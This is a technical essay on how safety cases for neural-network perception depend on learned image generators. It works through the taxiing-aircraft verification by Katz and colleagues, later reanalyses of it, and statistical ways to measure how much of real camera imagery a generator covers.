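# Learned image generators as assumptions in safety cases for machine-learning perception

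## Safety cases and certificates that depend on a generator

A learned image generator is a neural network trained on camera images to produce new ones. Given a situation, such as an aircraft three metres left of a runway's centreline, it outputs a synthetic picture of what the aircraft's camera might see there. Researchers use these generators to prove facts about a second neural network, which reads the camera's images. The proof covers every picture the generator can produce, but it applies to a real aircraft only once someone has shown that the real camera's pictures resemble the generated ones.

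In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) used an image generator to prove that a controller keeps a taxiing light aircraft on its runway. They noted that the guarantee holds for the images their generator can make. Anyone who wants to rely on such a proof for a car or an aircraft must argue separately that the guarantee extends to the images its camera will capture. Safety engineers present arguments of this kind in a safety case.

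### Perception networks

A perception network turns sensor data into a description of the surroundings. *The missing link* (2021), a paper on safety cases for automated driving, separates the task from the component that performs it. The task is a function that maps each input to the correct answer. In object detection, it maps each camera image to the set of boxes that enclose the objects in it. The component is a function that engineers build to approximate the task, with the same kinds of input and output. The same distinction applies to a runway network, whose output is two numbers, the aircraft's distance from the centreline and the angle of its nose. Some networks output a steering or braking command instead of a description.

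Training adjusts a perception network's weights until its outputs fit a set of examples, so engineers cannot tell from the design why it should be right about a new image. Testing alone cannot make up for this. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) work through the figures for commercial aircraft, where critical failures must occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. A team that relied only on failure-free testing would need about a billion hours of it, or some 115,000 years. This is why a proof that covers a whole set of images at once is appealing.

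### How a safety case fits together

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and environment. Many engineers draw it in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a diagram language that began at the University of York in the early 1990s. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines the symbols.

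A rectangle holds a claim, called a "goal". The runway network's goal might be "The estimate of distance from the centreline is never more than 1.5 metres wrong." A parallelogram holds the strategy, which explains how smaller claims support a larger one, such as "argument by proof over generated images". A circle holds a "solution", a reference to an item of evidence such as the output of the verification tool. Context sets the scope of a claim. For the runway network, it would include the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the system is meant to operate: this runway, in daylight, at taxiing speed. Arrows with solid heads point from claims to their support, and arrows with hollow heads point to context and assumptions.

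SCSC defines an assumption as "an intentionally unsubstantiated statement" and puts it in an oval marked "A". An assumption attached to a goal applies to the whole argument beneath that goal. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote templates for arguments about autonomous systems with machine learning, similarly say that a claim asserted without justification becomes an assumption.

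A runway safety case can therefore state "the generator represents what the camera will see" either as an assumption, in an oval, with nothing for an assessor to examine, or as a goal, in a rectangle, with its own evidence. Making it a goal takes more work, but the statement is a poor candidate for an assumption. Bloomfield and Rushby, writing about engineered systems in general, call assumptions about the environment "often the most difficult and fault-prone" part of the whole effort. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) uses the term "contextual doubt" for doubts about such assumptions, and mentions monitoring in operation as one way to manage them.

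A defeater is a specific reason to doubt some part of the case. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues distinguish rebutting defeaters from undercutting ones. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that the claim is false, such as a photograph from inside the ODD on which the network's estimate is four metres out. An undercutting defeater removes a reason for believing the claim without showing it to be false, such as the discovery that engineers compared the generator only with photographs from one dry afternoon. (SCSC instead classifies counter-arguments as rebutting and items of counter-evidence as undercutting.) The safety team must answer each defeater or accept it as residual risk, and accepted defeaters can stay visible in the finished GSN diagram.

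### Why a generator stands in for the set of real images

A proof needs a precise statement of what it covers. This is easy when a controller takes two numbers as input, because it is enough to give a range for each, such as −10 to 10 metres for distance and −10 to 10 degrees for angle. Katz and colleagues observe that, for a controller that takes images, one would have to "define all images in pixel space that look like a runway".

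Nobody knows how to specify, in terms of pixels, which images show a runway. Even at 8 by 16 pixels, with 256 shades of grey for each pixel, there are about 10<sup>308</sup> possible images, nearly all of them noise. In *CAMUS* (2019), Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues begin the specification of a pedestrian detector with "for all x in", followed by a question mark where the set of images should be. They also note that a rule that reliably said which images contain pedestrians, and where, would already be the perfect detector that everyone is trying to build. Breaking the concept into parts does not help either. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) points out that defining "pedestrian" by legs, torso, arms and head introduces four more concepts that nobody can specify in pixels.

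One way around the problem is to start from a real photograph and prove that small changes to its pixels cannot significantly alter the network's output. Such proofs of local robustness are common, but they do not cover a different sun angle or new skid marks. Another way is to derive the image from the scene's geometry. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that this works well for structured scenes such as runways and lane markings but struggles elsewhere. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) finds no established mathematical model of the images a deployed system might encounter, and describes using a generative model instead as a current approach.

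Girard-Satabin and colleagues quantify over a simulator's settings instead of over images, and require the network to recover from each image the settings that produced it. Their proof-of-concept simulator was a short script that drew one-pixel obstacles on a black-and-white grid, so they knew exactly what it could draw. Katz and colleagues instead used a learned generator, from a conditional generative adversarial network (conditional GAN). A GAN trains a generator, which makes images, against a discriminator, which learns to distinguish them from real ones. In a conditional GAN, the generator also receives the state it is supposed to depict.

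The state does not fully determine the image, since the same position on the runway looks different in low sun. The generator therefore takes extra inputs, called latent variables, that stand for whatever the state leaves out. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025), a driving study, uses ten latent variables, each between −1 and 1, intended to capture features such as lighting and road texture. Each variable's effect on the image is learned during training instead of being assigned in advance.

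Because the generator and the perception network are both neural networks, engineers can join them end to end. The combined network takes a handful of numbers as input instead of every pixel in an image, so existing verification tools can search its whole input range.

### The conditional certificate and its missing premise

Write *s* for the state, *z* for the latent variables, *G* for the generator and *f* for the perception network. Let *S* be the set of states and *Z* the set of latent values that the proof covers. Let *P*(*s*, *y*) mean that the output *y* is acceptable in state *s*, for instance that the estimated distance is within 1.5 metres of the true one. The conditional certificate then has this form:

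> For every *s* in *S* and every *z* in *Z*, *P*(*s*, *f*(*G*(*s*, *z*))) holds.

No real image appears in it. To reach a conclusion about the camera, the safety case needs a further premise in two halves, for some distance *e* between images:

> **Coverage.** For every *s* in *S* and every real image *x* that the camera can take in state *s*, there is a *z* in *Z* such that *x* lies within *e* of *G*(*s*, *z*). **Margin.** For every *s* in *S*, every *z* in *Z* and every image *x′* within *e* of *G*(*s*, *z*), *P*(*s*, *f*(*x′*)) holds.

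Any real image from state *s* lies within *e* of some image generated for that state (the first half), and the network's output is acceptable everywhere within that distance of that generated image (the second half), so it is acceptable on the real image too. The original certificate is the second half with *e* set to zero. It would be enough on its own only if the generator could reproduce every real image pixel for pixel, which Katz and colleagues consider unlikely even for the images it was trained on.

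A larger *e* makes coverage easier to establish but the margin harder. Suppose, for illustration, that the proof shows the estimate to be within 1.0 metre on every generated image, while the claim allows 1.5 metres, leaving 0.5 metres to spare. If a change of one unit in image distance can move the estimate by at most 0.25 metres, the claim holds up to *e* = 2. If it can move the estimate by 2 metres, the claim holds only up to *e* = 0.25, so every real image must lie within 0.25 units of a generated one. Verification tools can, at least in principle, determine the margin because it concerns two known networks. Coverage is a claim about the world, and a finite collection of photographs can support at most a statistical bound on the share of images that the generator misses.

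Distance in pixels may also be the wrong measure. Geng and colleagues require only that the controller act on the generated image as it would on the real one. They tested this on four simulated control tasks, using the simulator's images in place of real camera images. In one task, where a car must climb a hill, a generator trained only to reproduce images had far lower image error than a conditional GAN, but the car's path still deviated from the true one by 3.05% of the range of states, compared with 3.52% for the GAN. When the team also penalised differences in the controller's actions during training, the deviation fell to 0.07%. With a very heavy penalty, however, the images deteriorated and the generator fitted the particular controller instead of the camera. A safety case based on this kind of agreement would have to repeat the comparison whenever the controller changed.

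The gap between certificate and conclusion also arises with models other than image generators. In *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025) describe a general form in which a guarantee about a model, combined with an assumption that ties the model to the deployed system, yields a guarantee about that system. They extracted 423 assumptions from 104 papers on control, verification and runtime monitoring. Modelling assumptions accounted for 53.8% of the labels they assigned, and sensing and perception assumptions for 8.5%. They judged the sensing and perception assumptions underspecified even where safety depended on them. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey of robotic manipulation, likewise recommends that researchers make the gap between simulation and reality part of the safety argument.

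### What generator adequacy consists of

Generator adequacy is the claim that the generator represents real sensor images well enough for its use in the safety case. This claim depends on four properties, and a generator can have some without the others.

Coverage is the share of real images that lie within a stated distance of some image generated for the same state. The premise above requires complete coverage. A GAN can lose coverage through mode collapse, a well-known failure in which the generator settles on a few kinds of image that fool the discriminator. Katz and colleagues rejected one generator that drew only the gaps between the dashes of the centreline.

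State faithfulness means that a generated image shows the state it was generated for. Suppose a generator swaps left and right. Its images all look authentic, and every real photograph has a near match among them, but a controller that steers away from the centreline would pass the proof. The words "for the same state" in the definition of coverage guard against this, because a photograph taken three metres left of the centreline would have no near match among the images generated for that position.

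Verification tools can address state faithfulness directly. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a benchmark, proposed by Feiyang Cai, Ali Arjomandbigdeli and Stanley Bak, in which a generator draws a vehicle at a requested distance ahead. A discriminator estimates the distance from the picture, and the tool must check that the estimate agrees with the requested distance over a whole range of inputs. However, the discriminator is also a learned network, and if it misreads distances in the same way that the generator misdraws them, the check succeeds even though the pictures are wrong.

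Realism means that the generated images could have come from the real sensor. It is the easiest property to see, but it does not reliably indicate whether a generator has the others. *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026) compares two driving world models, which are networks that generate video of how a scene unfolds after a driving action. The model with the better visual quality was worse at following the commanded actions. A comparison of two models cannot establish how often this happens, but it is enough to show that a visual quality score cannot replace a score for following actions. The last property is that the generator produces each kind of image about as often as the camera will meet it.

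How much each property matters depends on what the safety case does with the generator.

| Use | Poor coverage | Poor state faithfulness | Poor realism | Wrong frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof for all images | Conclusion can be false for real images | Can certify wrong behaviour, unless coverage is complete state by state | Proof becomes harder | No effect |
| Search for failures | Search misses real failures | Search scores answers against the wrong state | Search reports false failures | Effort goes to the wrong places |
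| Estimate of failure probability | Estimate leaves out some conditions | Estimate counts errors wrongly | Estimate includes impossible images | Estimate is wrong |

Impossible images in a generator's output don't invalidate a safety proof, though missing images can. If the network behaves acceptably on every image the generator can produce, the conclusion still holds for the possible ones. But the extra images make verification harder and can prevent a proof from being found. Geng and colleagues measured this effect by comparing a conditional GAN with a generator that has no latent variables. The verification tool computes an interval for the safety margin, and that interval was between 1.9 and 69 times wider with the GAN, in part because the latent variables allow a far larger set of images than the camera produces. Removing the latent variables suits tasks in which each state has exactly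 one image. On a real runway, where the light changes, a generator without them would have to include the lighting in the state or leave some possible images uncovered.

Both kinds of error harm a search for failures, but missing a real failure is worse than reporting a false one. Engineers can investigate a reported failure, for example by photographing the runway from the same position, whereas the search won't reveal failures that lie outside the generator's range.

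When a safety case claims a failure probability, it matters how often the generator draws each condition. Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020), in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, define a network's failure probability as the sum of the probabilities that each input it gets wrong will occur in service. They call the probabilities of inputs in service the operational profile. Suppose a runway network errs on one wet-runway image in 100 and one dry-runway image in 100,000. If the generator draws a wet runway 1% of the time, the estimated failure rate is about 0.00011 per image. If the runway is wet 20% of the time in service, the true rate is about 0.0020, roughly eighteen times the estimate, even though every generated image was realistic and showed the right state.

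## The taxiing aircraft verified through generated runway images

Katz and colleagues tried their method on a single task, in which a neural network uses images from a camera on the right wing to steer a light aircraft as it taxis along a runway at 5 metres per second. The task is small enough to follow from the first image to the finished proof. Several later teams have reanalysed it, so readers can see which parts of the argument have become stronger since 2021.

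### The aircraft and its controller

Two numbers describe the aircraft's state: its distance *p* from the centreline, in metres, and the angle *θ* between its nose and the centreline, in degrees. Once a second, a perception network estimates both numbers from the current image. A fixed rule then turns the estimates into a steering angle *φ*, also in degrees:

> *φ* = −0.74 × (estimated *p*) − 0.44 × (estimated *θ*)

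The minus signs in the rule mean that the aircraft steers back towards the centreline. If it is 5 metres to one side and pointing parallel to the line, and the estimates are perfect, the rule steers it 3.7 degrees towards the line. After one second the nose has turned by about that angle, and the aircraft has moved roughly 16 centimetres closer to the line. A perception error of one metre in the distance changes the steering by 0.74 degrees, and an error of one degree in the heading changes it by 0.44 degrees.

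Katz and colleagues wanted to know whether the controller could ever steer the aircraft off the runway (more than 10 metres from the centreline), and whether it would bring the aircraft close to the centre and keep it there.

### A generator small enough to verify

The team collected 10,000 images from X-Plane, a flight simulator, and recorded the aircraft's state for each. They then reduced each image from 200 by 360 colour pixels (216,000 numbers) to 8 by 16 greyscale pixels (128 numbers). The perception network also takes images of this size as input, so the reduction is part of the system's design, not an approximation made for the proof.

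They then trained a conditional GAN on the reduced images. Its generator takes the distance, the heading and two latent variables as inputs. The state does not include how far the aircraft has rolled along the runway, so the latent variables have to account for anything that changes along the way, such as whether a centreline dash or a gap is in view.

The first generator was a deep convolutional network, which builds an image by sliding small filters across it. Such networks produce good images but are hard to verify, so Katz and colleagues trained a smaller network to reproduce the large one's images, a step called distillation. The small network uses only fully connected layers and rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Such a network computes a function made of flat pieces, and verification tools can prove limits on its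 output.

Joining the small generator to the perception network produced a single network with four inputs and two outputs. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024), which later reanalysed the system, counts eight layers in this combined network.

### From steering limits to a proof about the runway

The analysis divides the possible states into a grid of 128 intervals for distance (from −11 to 11 metres) and 128 for heading (from −30 to 30 degrees). This gives 16,384 cells, each about 17 centimetres by half a degree.

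For each cell, a verification tool finds limits on the steering angle that hold for every state in the cell and every pair of latent values between −0.8 and 0.8. The limits therefore cover every image the generator can produce from these inputs.

The next step is to work out where the aircraft could be one second later. The new heading increases with both the starting heading and the steering angle, so its upper limit comes from the highest values of both and its lower limit from the lowest. For example, if a cell covers headings from 0 to 0.47 degrees and the tool limits the steering to between −4 and −3 degrees, the new heading lies between about −4 and −2.5 degrees, because at this speed and wheelbase one second of steering turns the nose by about the steering angle. The same reasoning gives a range for the new distance. The two ranges form a rectangle, and every grid cell that overlaps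 it counts as a possible successor.

Once each cell has a list of successors, the analyst can answer both questions without simulating any runs. To find where the aircraft ends up, the analyst starts with a set of cells and repeatedly replaces it with the set of their successors until the set stops changing. To find the safe starting states, the analyst marks every cell that lies off the runway, then repeatedly marks every cell with a marked successor until no more cells can be marked. No sequence of generated images can take the aircraft off the runway if it starts in an unmarked cell.

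Each approximation in this procedure is conservative. The rectangles include states that the aircraft cannot reach, and rounding them up to whole cells adds more. The latent variables may also take new values at every step, so the proof covers a runway whose appearance changes each second in any way the generator can produce.

### What Katz and colleagues proved

The controller keeps the aircraft on the runway from any starting position on it if the initial heading error is small enough. For the remaining states, the analysis is inconclusive. Some of these states are unsafe even if the perception network makes no error. For example, an aircraft 9.9 metres from the centreline and pointing 30 degrees outwards crosses the 10-metre limit within the first second. Other states may be safe, but the approximations are too loose to prove it, and the method does not distinguish the two kinds. *Verification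 of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* reports that a rerun with one control decision per second, using a slightly different analysis, verified 90% of the state space.

The second result was that, starting from all states within 10 metres and 10 degrees of the centreline, the set of reachable cells shrank to a small region around the centre and stopped changing within 16 seconds. That time depends on the details of the computation. The continuous-time paper gives 20 seconds for the corresponding figure in the 2022 journal version, and Cai and colleagues obtained 22 seconds by rerunning the original method. All three computations show convergence, but anyone relying on the number in a safety case would have to specify which computation produced it.

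### The recall metric and a generator that failed it

These results say nothing about an image the generator cannot draw. Katz and colleagues therefore measured how well it could reproduce the images it was supposed to represent. The measure is called recall, and it is a form of coverage. For a chosen maximum deviation *d*,

> recall(*d*) = the share of training images that lie within *d* of some image the generator can produce.

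Recall rises towards 1 as *d* grows. Katz (2023) plots this curve for deviations between 0 and 2.5 and compares two versions of the generator in slides from her thesis defence, *Safe Machine Learning-Based Perception via Closed-Loop Analysis*.

One generator had mode collapse and never produced an image with a centreline dash. Each of its images was a plausible view of a runway, so someone checking a sample by eye could easily have accepted the generator. Recall revealed the fault because training images that showed a dash had no close match among the generated ones.

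The proof would not have exposed a collapsed generator. A generator whose images vary less tends to produce a narrower range of steering angles in each cell, which makes safety easier to prove. A collapsed generator can therefore look like an improvement if it is judged only by the size of the verified region. For this reason, a safety case should never report the verified region without a coverage figure for the generator behind it.

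### How a safety assessor would read the evidence

Katz and colleagues did not overstate their result. The abstract of the journal version limits the guarantees to images that the generator can produce, and it presents the recall metric for that reason. They aimed to develop a verification method, not to put the aircraft into service. Still, an assessor deciding whether a real aircraft could rely on the proof would find much less support for the generator than for the mathematics.

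The team computed recall on the images it had used for training, a step that Katz's slides list as the third in the method. A generator that had memorised its training set would score well on this test and could still fail on the next image from the same camera. Recall on the training set can reveal a bad generator, as it did with the missing dashes, but it cannot show that a generator is good. To show that, the team would need to test on images kept out of training, which could also be used to calculate a confidence bound on the share of images that the generator misses.

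The team had 10,000 images for 16,384 cells, so at least 6,384 cells, or 39% of the grid, contain no training image. The steering limits in those cells depend entirely on how the generator interpolates between its training images. It may do this well, because the view changes smoothly as the aircraft moves, but recall provides no direct evidence either way. A generator with 98% recall overall could also miss most of the views from one part of the grid, such as the runway's edge, where a steering error does the most harm.

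A more basic limitation is that the "real" images came from a simulator, X-Plane. Perfect recall would show that the generator can reproduce X-Plane's images of a runway, but it would still need to be shown that X-Plane reproduces what a wing camera captures through glare, lens dirt and vibration. The images also came from one 200-metre stretch of runway, which the aircraft covers in 40 seconds. Other stretches may have worn paint, tyre marks or a taxiway junction. The operational design domain for this proof should therefore be stated as that stretch, in the simulator, under the simulated conditions.

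The choice of distance also matters. Katz and colleagues plotted recall against deviation, but they did not connect any point on the curve to the controller's sensitivity. The same deviation can describe very different changes. In Euclidean distance, turning one pixel from black to white is as large a change as shifting all 128 pixels by about 9% of the brightness range. In an image this small, changing that one pixel could remove most of a centreline dash, while the uniform shift might be a slight haze.

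The analyst can use the reachability method to choose the distance. Suppose a verification tool could show that no change of up to *d* to a generated image moves the steering by more than half a degree. The analyst could then widen the steering limits in every cell by half a degree on each side and repeat the computation. If the aircraft still stayed on the runway, the proof would cover every image within *d* of one generated for the same state, and recall at that *d* would be the number to report. Katz and colleagues left noise around the generated images to future work, so their certificate has no such margin.

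The last concern is that the team narrowed the latent range to ±0.8 after artefacts appeared in some generated images. This is a reasonable way to exclude impossible images, but it may also exclude some realistic ones. If each variable had originally run from −1 to 1, the change would discard 36% of the latent square, and some real images might have had their closest generated match in the discarded part. An assessor should therefore check that the recall figure and the proof use the same latent range.

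All of these are undercutting defeaters, and together they remove most of the reason to think that the proof settles the matter.

### Tighter proofs over the same images

Cai and colleagues set out to reduce the excess caution in the original analysis. They identified two sources of it.

The original method treats the steering limits within each cell as independent of the aircraft's state. It therefore allows for the worst heading in the cell combined with the weakest correction. This combination may never occur, because an aircraft that points further outwards generally gets a stronger correction. Cai and colleagues preserved this link between heading and correction by analysing the generator, the controller and the aircraft's motion together, an approach they call composition.

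The other source is rounding. The original method expands the set of reachable states to whole cells after every step, and the added states spread further in the next. Cai and colleagues chained two control steps into one larger network and rounded only at the end, a technique they call unrolling. Starting from a single cell, the original method found 55 reachable cells after two steps. Composition alone reduced this to 40, and adding unrolling reduced it to 25.

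The table gives their results for the full analysis, from the same starting states that Katz and colleagues used.

| Method | Time to converge | Reachable cells at the end | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original method, rerun | 22 s | 661 | Not given |
| Composition | 22 s | 383 | 51 hours |
| Composition and two-step unrolling | 26 s | 240 | 3,955 hours |

The original method's final region is 175% larger than the one from two-step unrolling. The new methods' extra precision sometimes makes a proof possible. When Cai and colleagues doubled the width and height of the cells, two-step unrolling could still show that the aircraft stays on the runway, but the original method and composition alone could not. With a less trained controller, both new methods succeeded and the original failed.

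None of this work adds evidence about the generator. A smaller reachable region is a more exact answer to the same question about the same generated images. Cai and colleagues kept the two latent variables and their ±0.8 range, and acknowledge that "safety of the cGAN [conditional GAN] does not guarantee safety in the real world."

Their second case study, in which a car must brake before it hits a stopped vehicle, shows how much can depend on the latent range. A generator with four latent variables produces the view ahead. With three steps unrolled, the analysis proved 2,669 of 10,000 cells safe. Simulation found unsafe runs from another 3,463, and 3,868 remained undecided. The proof confines each latent variable to between −0.01 and 0.01, but the generator is described as drawing them from a standard normal distribution, which would put all four in that range about four times in a billion.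 The restriction may matter little if the latent variables barely affect the picture, but Cai and colleagues report no coverage figure that would settle this, and an assessor could not discover the problem from the count of safe cells alone.

*Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* addresses another limitation of the original proof, which assumed that the controller acts once a second. Faster control normally improves steering but makes this kind of proof harder. At 100 decisions per second, the aircraft moves sideways by at most 2.5 centimetres between decisions. If that movement touches the neighbouring cell, rounding adds the whole 17-centimetre cell to the reachable set. A hundred such roundings can extend the set by 17 metres in one second, although the aircraft can travel only 5 metres in that time. The verified share of the state space therefore fell from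 90% at one decision per second to 76% at ten and zero at a hundred.

The paper's solution is to treat steering as continuous. In each cell, the team replaced the joined network with a simple linear formula plus an error band, then used standard tools for continuous motion. They reported 84% of the state space as verifiable, but the proof is valid only if the error band really contains the network's output. The team used verification tools to check this, and for about 80% of the cells the tools ran out of time or stopped with an error. A few of the remaining cells produced counterexamples just outside the band. After the team widened the bands by 10%, the verifiable share was 83%, and the checks gave similar results. The continuous-time result is therefore less firmly proved than the original one, and it uses the same kind of generator with the same latent range.

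### Work that changes the generator or its premise

Other successors deal more directly with whether the generator is adequate. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* states the coverage premise as an assumption of its theorem, with *ε* as the permitted distance between real and generated images. The reachability analysis then allows for every image within *ε* of a generated one, and the team proved that, if the assumption holds, the resulting region contains every state the real system can reach. This supplies the margin that Katz and colleagues had left to future work.

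The same study replaces the grid with a random sample of starting states while still covering all latent values. If *N* is the number of sampled states and *V* the number from which the tool can prove safety, then with confidence 1 − *δ* the probability that a new starting state is safe is at least

> *V*/*N* − √( ln(2/*δ*) / (2*N*) ).

The team sampled 2,000 states. If all of them passed, this formula would give a probability of at least 97% with 95% confidence. That probability reflects uncertainty about where the aircraft or car starts, but not about the generator, because the theorem takes *ε* as given. The team reported no measured value of *ε* and said that in practice the assumption amounts to having enough training data and a rich enough generator. In one experiment, they used a physical camera on a one-tenth-scale car in a miniature city, with 400 hand-labelled photographs to adapt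 a generator trained in simulation. Estimating *ε* would require photographs like these that were kept out of training.

Geng and colleagues tested their generator, which has no latent variables, on images kept out of training. Across their four tasks, its mean squared image error was between 3.2 and 16.6 times lower than that of a conditional GAN, and the error in the controller's resulting action was between 1.6 and 16.9 times lower. This is better evidence than recall on training images, although the camera was again simulated. They state that their certificates hold only for the system with the generator in the loop, and leave the transfer to the real system to future work, for which they suggest a statistical bound on how far the two systems' paths diverge.

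A visual controller can also be verified without a learned generator. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, note that methods based on learned generators may fail to enclose all the states a system can reach, because the images come from a learned model. They instead divide a scene into objects, such as the two arms of a jointed pendulum, and describe how each object rotates or shifts in the image as the state changes. From this they calculate limits on every pixel and pass them through the controller. The limits are guaranteed to hold for any scene that consists of those objects moving in those ways, as in the simple simulated environments they tested. For a runway, an assessor would have to judge whether a few moving shapes can account for shadows, worn paint and wet asphalt. The safety case would therefore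 still depend on an assumption about real images, though one that is easier to inspect.

The most recent successor, *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026), comes partly from the same Stanford group as the original. It gives each latent variable a physical meaning by recording the simulator's settings, such as the lighting, with every training image and training the generator to produce the image from the state and those settings. An engineer can then compare the latent range in the proof with the operational design domain and see which lighting conditions it leaves out. A conditional GAN doesn't allow this comparison because a latent range of ±0.8 corresponds to no particular set of conditions.

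The design also helps with state faithfulness. The state alone determines the layout of the picture. The latent variables can only rescale and shift whole channels, much like adjusting brightness and contrast, so they should not be able to move the centreline. The same restriction may make the generator worse at reproducing effects that have their own shape, such as the shadow of a passing cloud.

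Akinwande and colleagues tested their generator on both the taxiing and the braking task. It reproduced images kept out of training more accurately than the earlier GANs, including one with 130 times as many parameters. They also built a stronger verification procedure, which settles a cell by either proving it safe or finding a crash, and ran it on the braking task only. With the earlier GAN, the procedure settled all the cells that Cai and colleagues had left undecided, about 38% of the total. With the new generator, it settled more than 80% of the state space on a colour version of the task.

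A safety case should credit these two advances separately. The result with the earlier GAN strengthens only the proof, while the comparison on unseen images supports the generator's accuracy. Those images came from a simulator, however, and Akinwande and colleagues write that the guarantee holds for the real system only as far as the model is faithful. They supplied a more accurate generator for the taxiing aircraft but did not supply a new proof.

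## Measuring how much of reality a generator covers

Akinwande and colleagues compared generators by their average error on unseen images, but the coverage premise depends on the share of real images that have a close enough generated match. Wong and Kolter (2020) came close to measuring this share in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*. They defined what a learned set of images should contain and tested their generators on held-out data, including some real photographs.

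### A generator trained on pairs of images

Their generator starts from an image instead of a state. Given a photograph of a room, for example, it generates an image of the same room under different lighting. To train it, they needed pairs of images showing the same thing under different conditions, but they did not need a formula for the difference.

They used a conditional variational autoencoder (CVAE), which has three parts. The encoder takes both images of a pair and outputs a range of latent values, given as a mean and a spread, that describes how the second image differs from the first. The decoder takes the first image and a latent value from that range and produces an approximation of the second image. The prior network takes only the first image and predicts the range that the encoder will output.

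Training reduces the error in the redrawn image and also the gap between the encoder's range and the prior network's prediction. Without the second penalty, the encoder could put each pair's latent values anywhere, and nobody could find them again without already having the second image. After training, the decoder and the prior network define the learned set for an image *x*:

The set *S*(*x*) contains every image the decoder generates from *x* and a latent value within *r* predicted spreads of the predicted mean.

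CVAE training has an advantage for coverage over GAN training, which allows mode collapse, where the generator leaves out some kinds of image. A CVAE has to reconstruct every training image, so leaving out a kind of image increases its error.

### What a learned set should contain

Wong and Kolter's "necessary subset" property defines coverage for one pair of images: the learned set must contain a close match for the real second image. Their "sufficient likelihood" property requires the real image to be reasonably probable when the generator draws at random. This second property matters for training data and for estimates of failure probability, but a proof over the whole set doesn't need it.

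They proved that a well-trained CVAE has both properties. To prove the necessary subset property, they start from the average squared error of the redrawn image over the encoder's range. If that average is small, some latent value near the middle of the range must also have a small error. For example, at least one value in the central region that holds half the probability has a squared error no more than twice the average. If the prior network also predicts the encoder's range well, this value lies within a known radius of the predicted mean, so its image belongs to the learned set.

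The theorem shows that a low training loss implies coverage, but only for pairs on which the loss is low. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes the condition as a bound on the population-level loss, meaning the loss over all pairs that could occur. A safety case would have to establish that bound from data, so it would still need held-out images.

### Results on held-out images

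Wong and Kolter tested two generators of natural-looking variation. The first learned 12 kinds of corruption, such as fog, snow and blur, that software had applied to small CIFAR-10 photographs. The second learned real changes in lighting from about a thousand scenes, each photographed under 25 lighting conditions. For each held-out pair of images, they searched for the latent values that brought the generator's output closest to the second image. An imperfect search can only overstate the remaining distance, which makes the generator's coverage look worse than it is.

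The closest matches had an average error of 0.005 for the corruptions and 0.006 for the lighting. Images drawn at random from the learned sets had errors of 0.029 and 0.049, six to eight times as large. This is good evidence that the generators had learned the variation rather than just memorised their training images.

The average of 0.006 still doesn't measure coverage, because it would also result if the generator reproduced 90% of the pairs perfectly and missed the other 10% by 0.06. To support a proof, Wong and Kolter would have had to fix a distance and count the pairs beyond it. *Rethinking Generative Mode Coverage* (2019) avoids averages by defining coverage separately for each data point, and trains a mixture of generators so that every point in the dataset receives at least a minimum share. But that guarantee applies only to images already in the dataset, not to new ones from the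 camera.

The size of the learned set also depends on data. Wong and Kolter set its radius *r* to the largest latent distance they found among validation pairs, which for the lighting generator came from 25 scenes. Even if the next scene came from the same source, the chance that it would contain a more extreme change could be as high as 1 in 26, or about 4%.

### How much they could certify

Wong and Kolter used randomised smoothing to certify a classifier over a learned set. They added random noise to the latent values, classified 10,000 of the resulting images and took the most common answer. If the majority is large enough, no change in the latent values below a calculated size can alter that answer. Each certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong.

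For the corruptions, they measured certified accuracy at three radii, which contained 25%, 50% and 75% of the corrupted images' latent positions. With the strongest noise, the classifier was certifiably right on 39.4% of test images at the middle radius, 3.9, and on none at the largest, 10.2. The full learned set had a radius of 28. In the lighting task, a network labelled each pixel by material. It was right on 30.7% of pixels under changed lighting, and certifiably right on 12.4% at the radius that contained half the lighting changes.

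Wong and Kolter found that each corruption occupies its own band of latent distances, so the missing half is concentrated in certain corruptions. A radius of 5 includes defocus blur, motion blur and image compression but leaves out fog, frost and snow. A certificate at radius 3.9 therefore doesn't apply to the weather that a driving safety case would most need to address.

*Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (2022) replaced the random sampling with formal verification of the classifier and generator together, for sheared handwritten digits and foggy CIFAR-10 images. This makes the certificate stronger, but like the original runway proof, it covers only images the generator can produce, not images that differ slightly from them.

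### From coverage to a failure rate

Suppose that a proof does include a margin, so that the property *P* holds for every image within *e* of a generated one. Call a real image uncovered if it lies further than *e* from every image generated for its state, and let *u* be the probability that an image taken in service is uncovered. A covered image cannot violate *P*. Therefore

> probability of a violation ≤ *u*.

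To estimate *u*, the safety team takes *n* independent photographs in service conditions, records the true state for each and looks for the nearest generated image. If all *n* turn out to be covered, *u* is probably small. The chance of that result is (1 − *u*)<sup>*n*</sup>, and the 95% upper limit is the value of *u* at which this chance falls to 5%:

> *u* ≤ 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup> ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, 2.996, rounded up. If all 3,000 photographs are covered, the limit is 0.1%. To reach one in a million, the team needs about 3 million photographs. A few uncovered images weaken the result without invalidating it. Three among 3,000 raise the limit to 0.26%.

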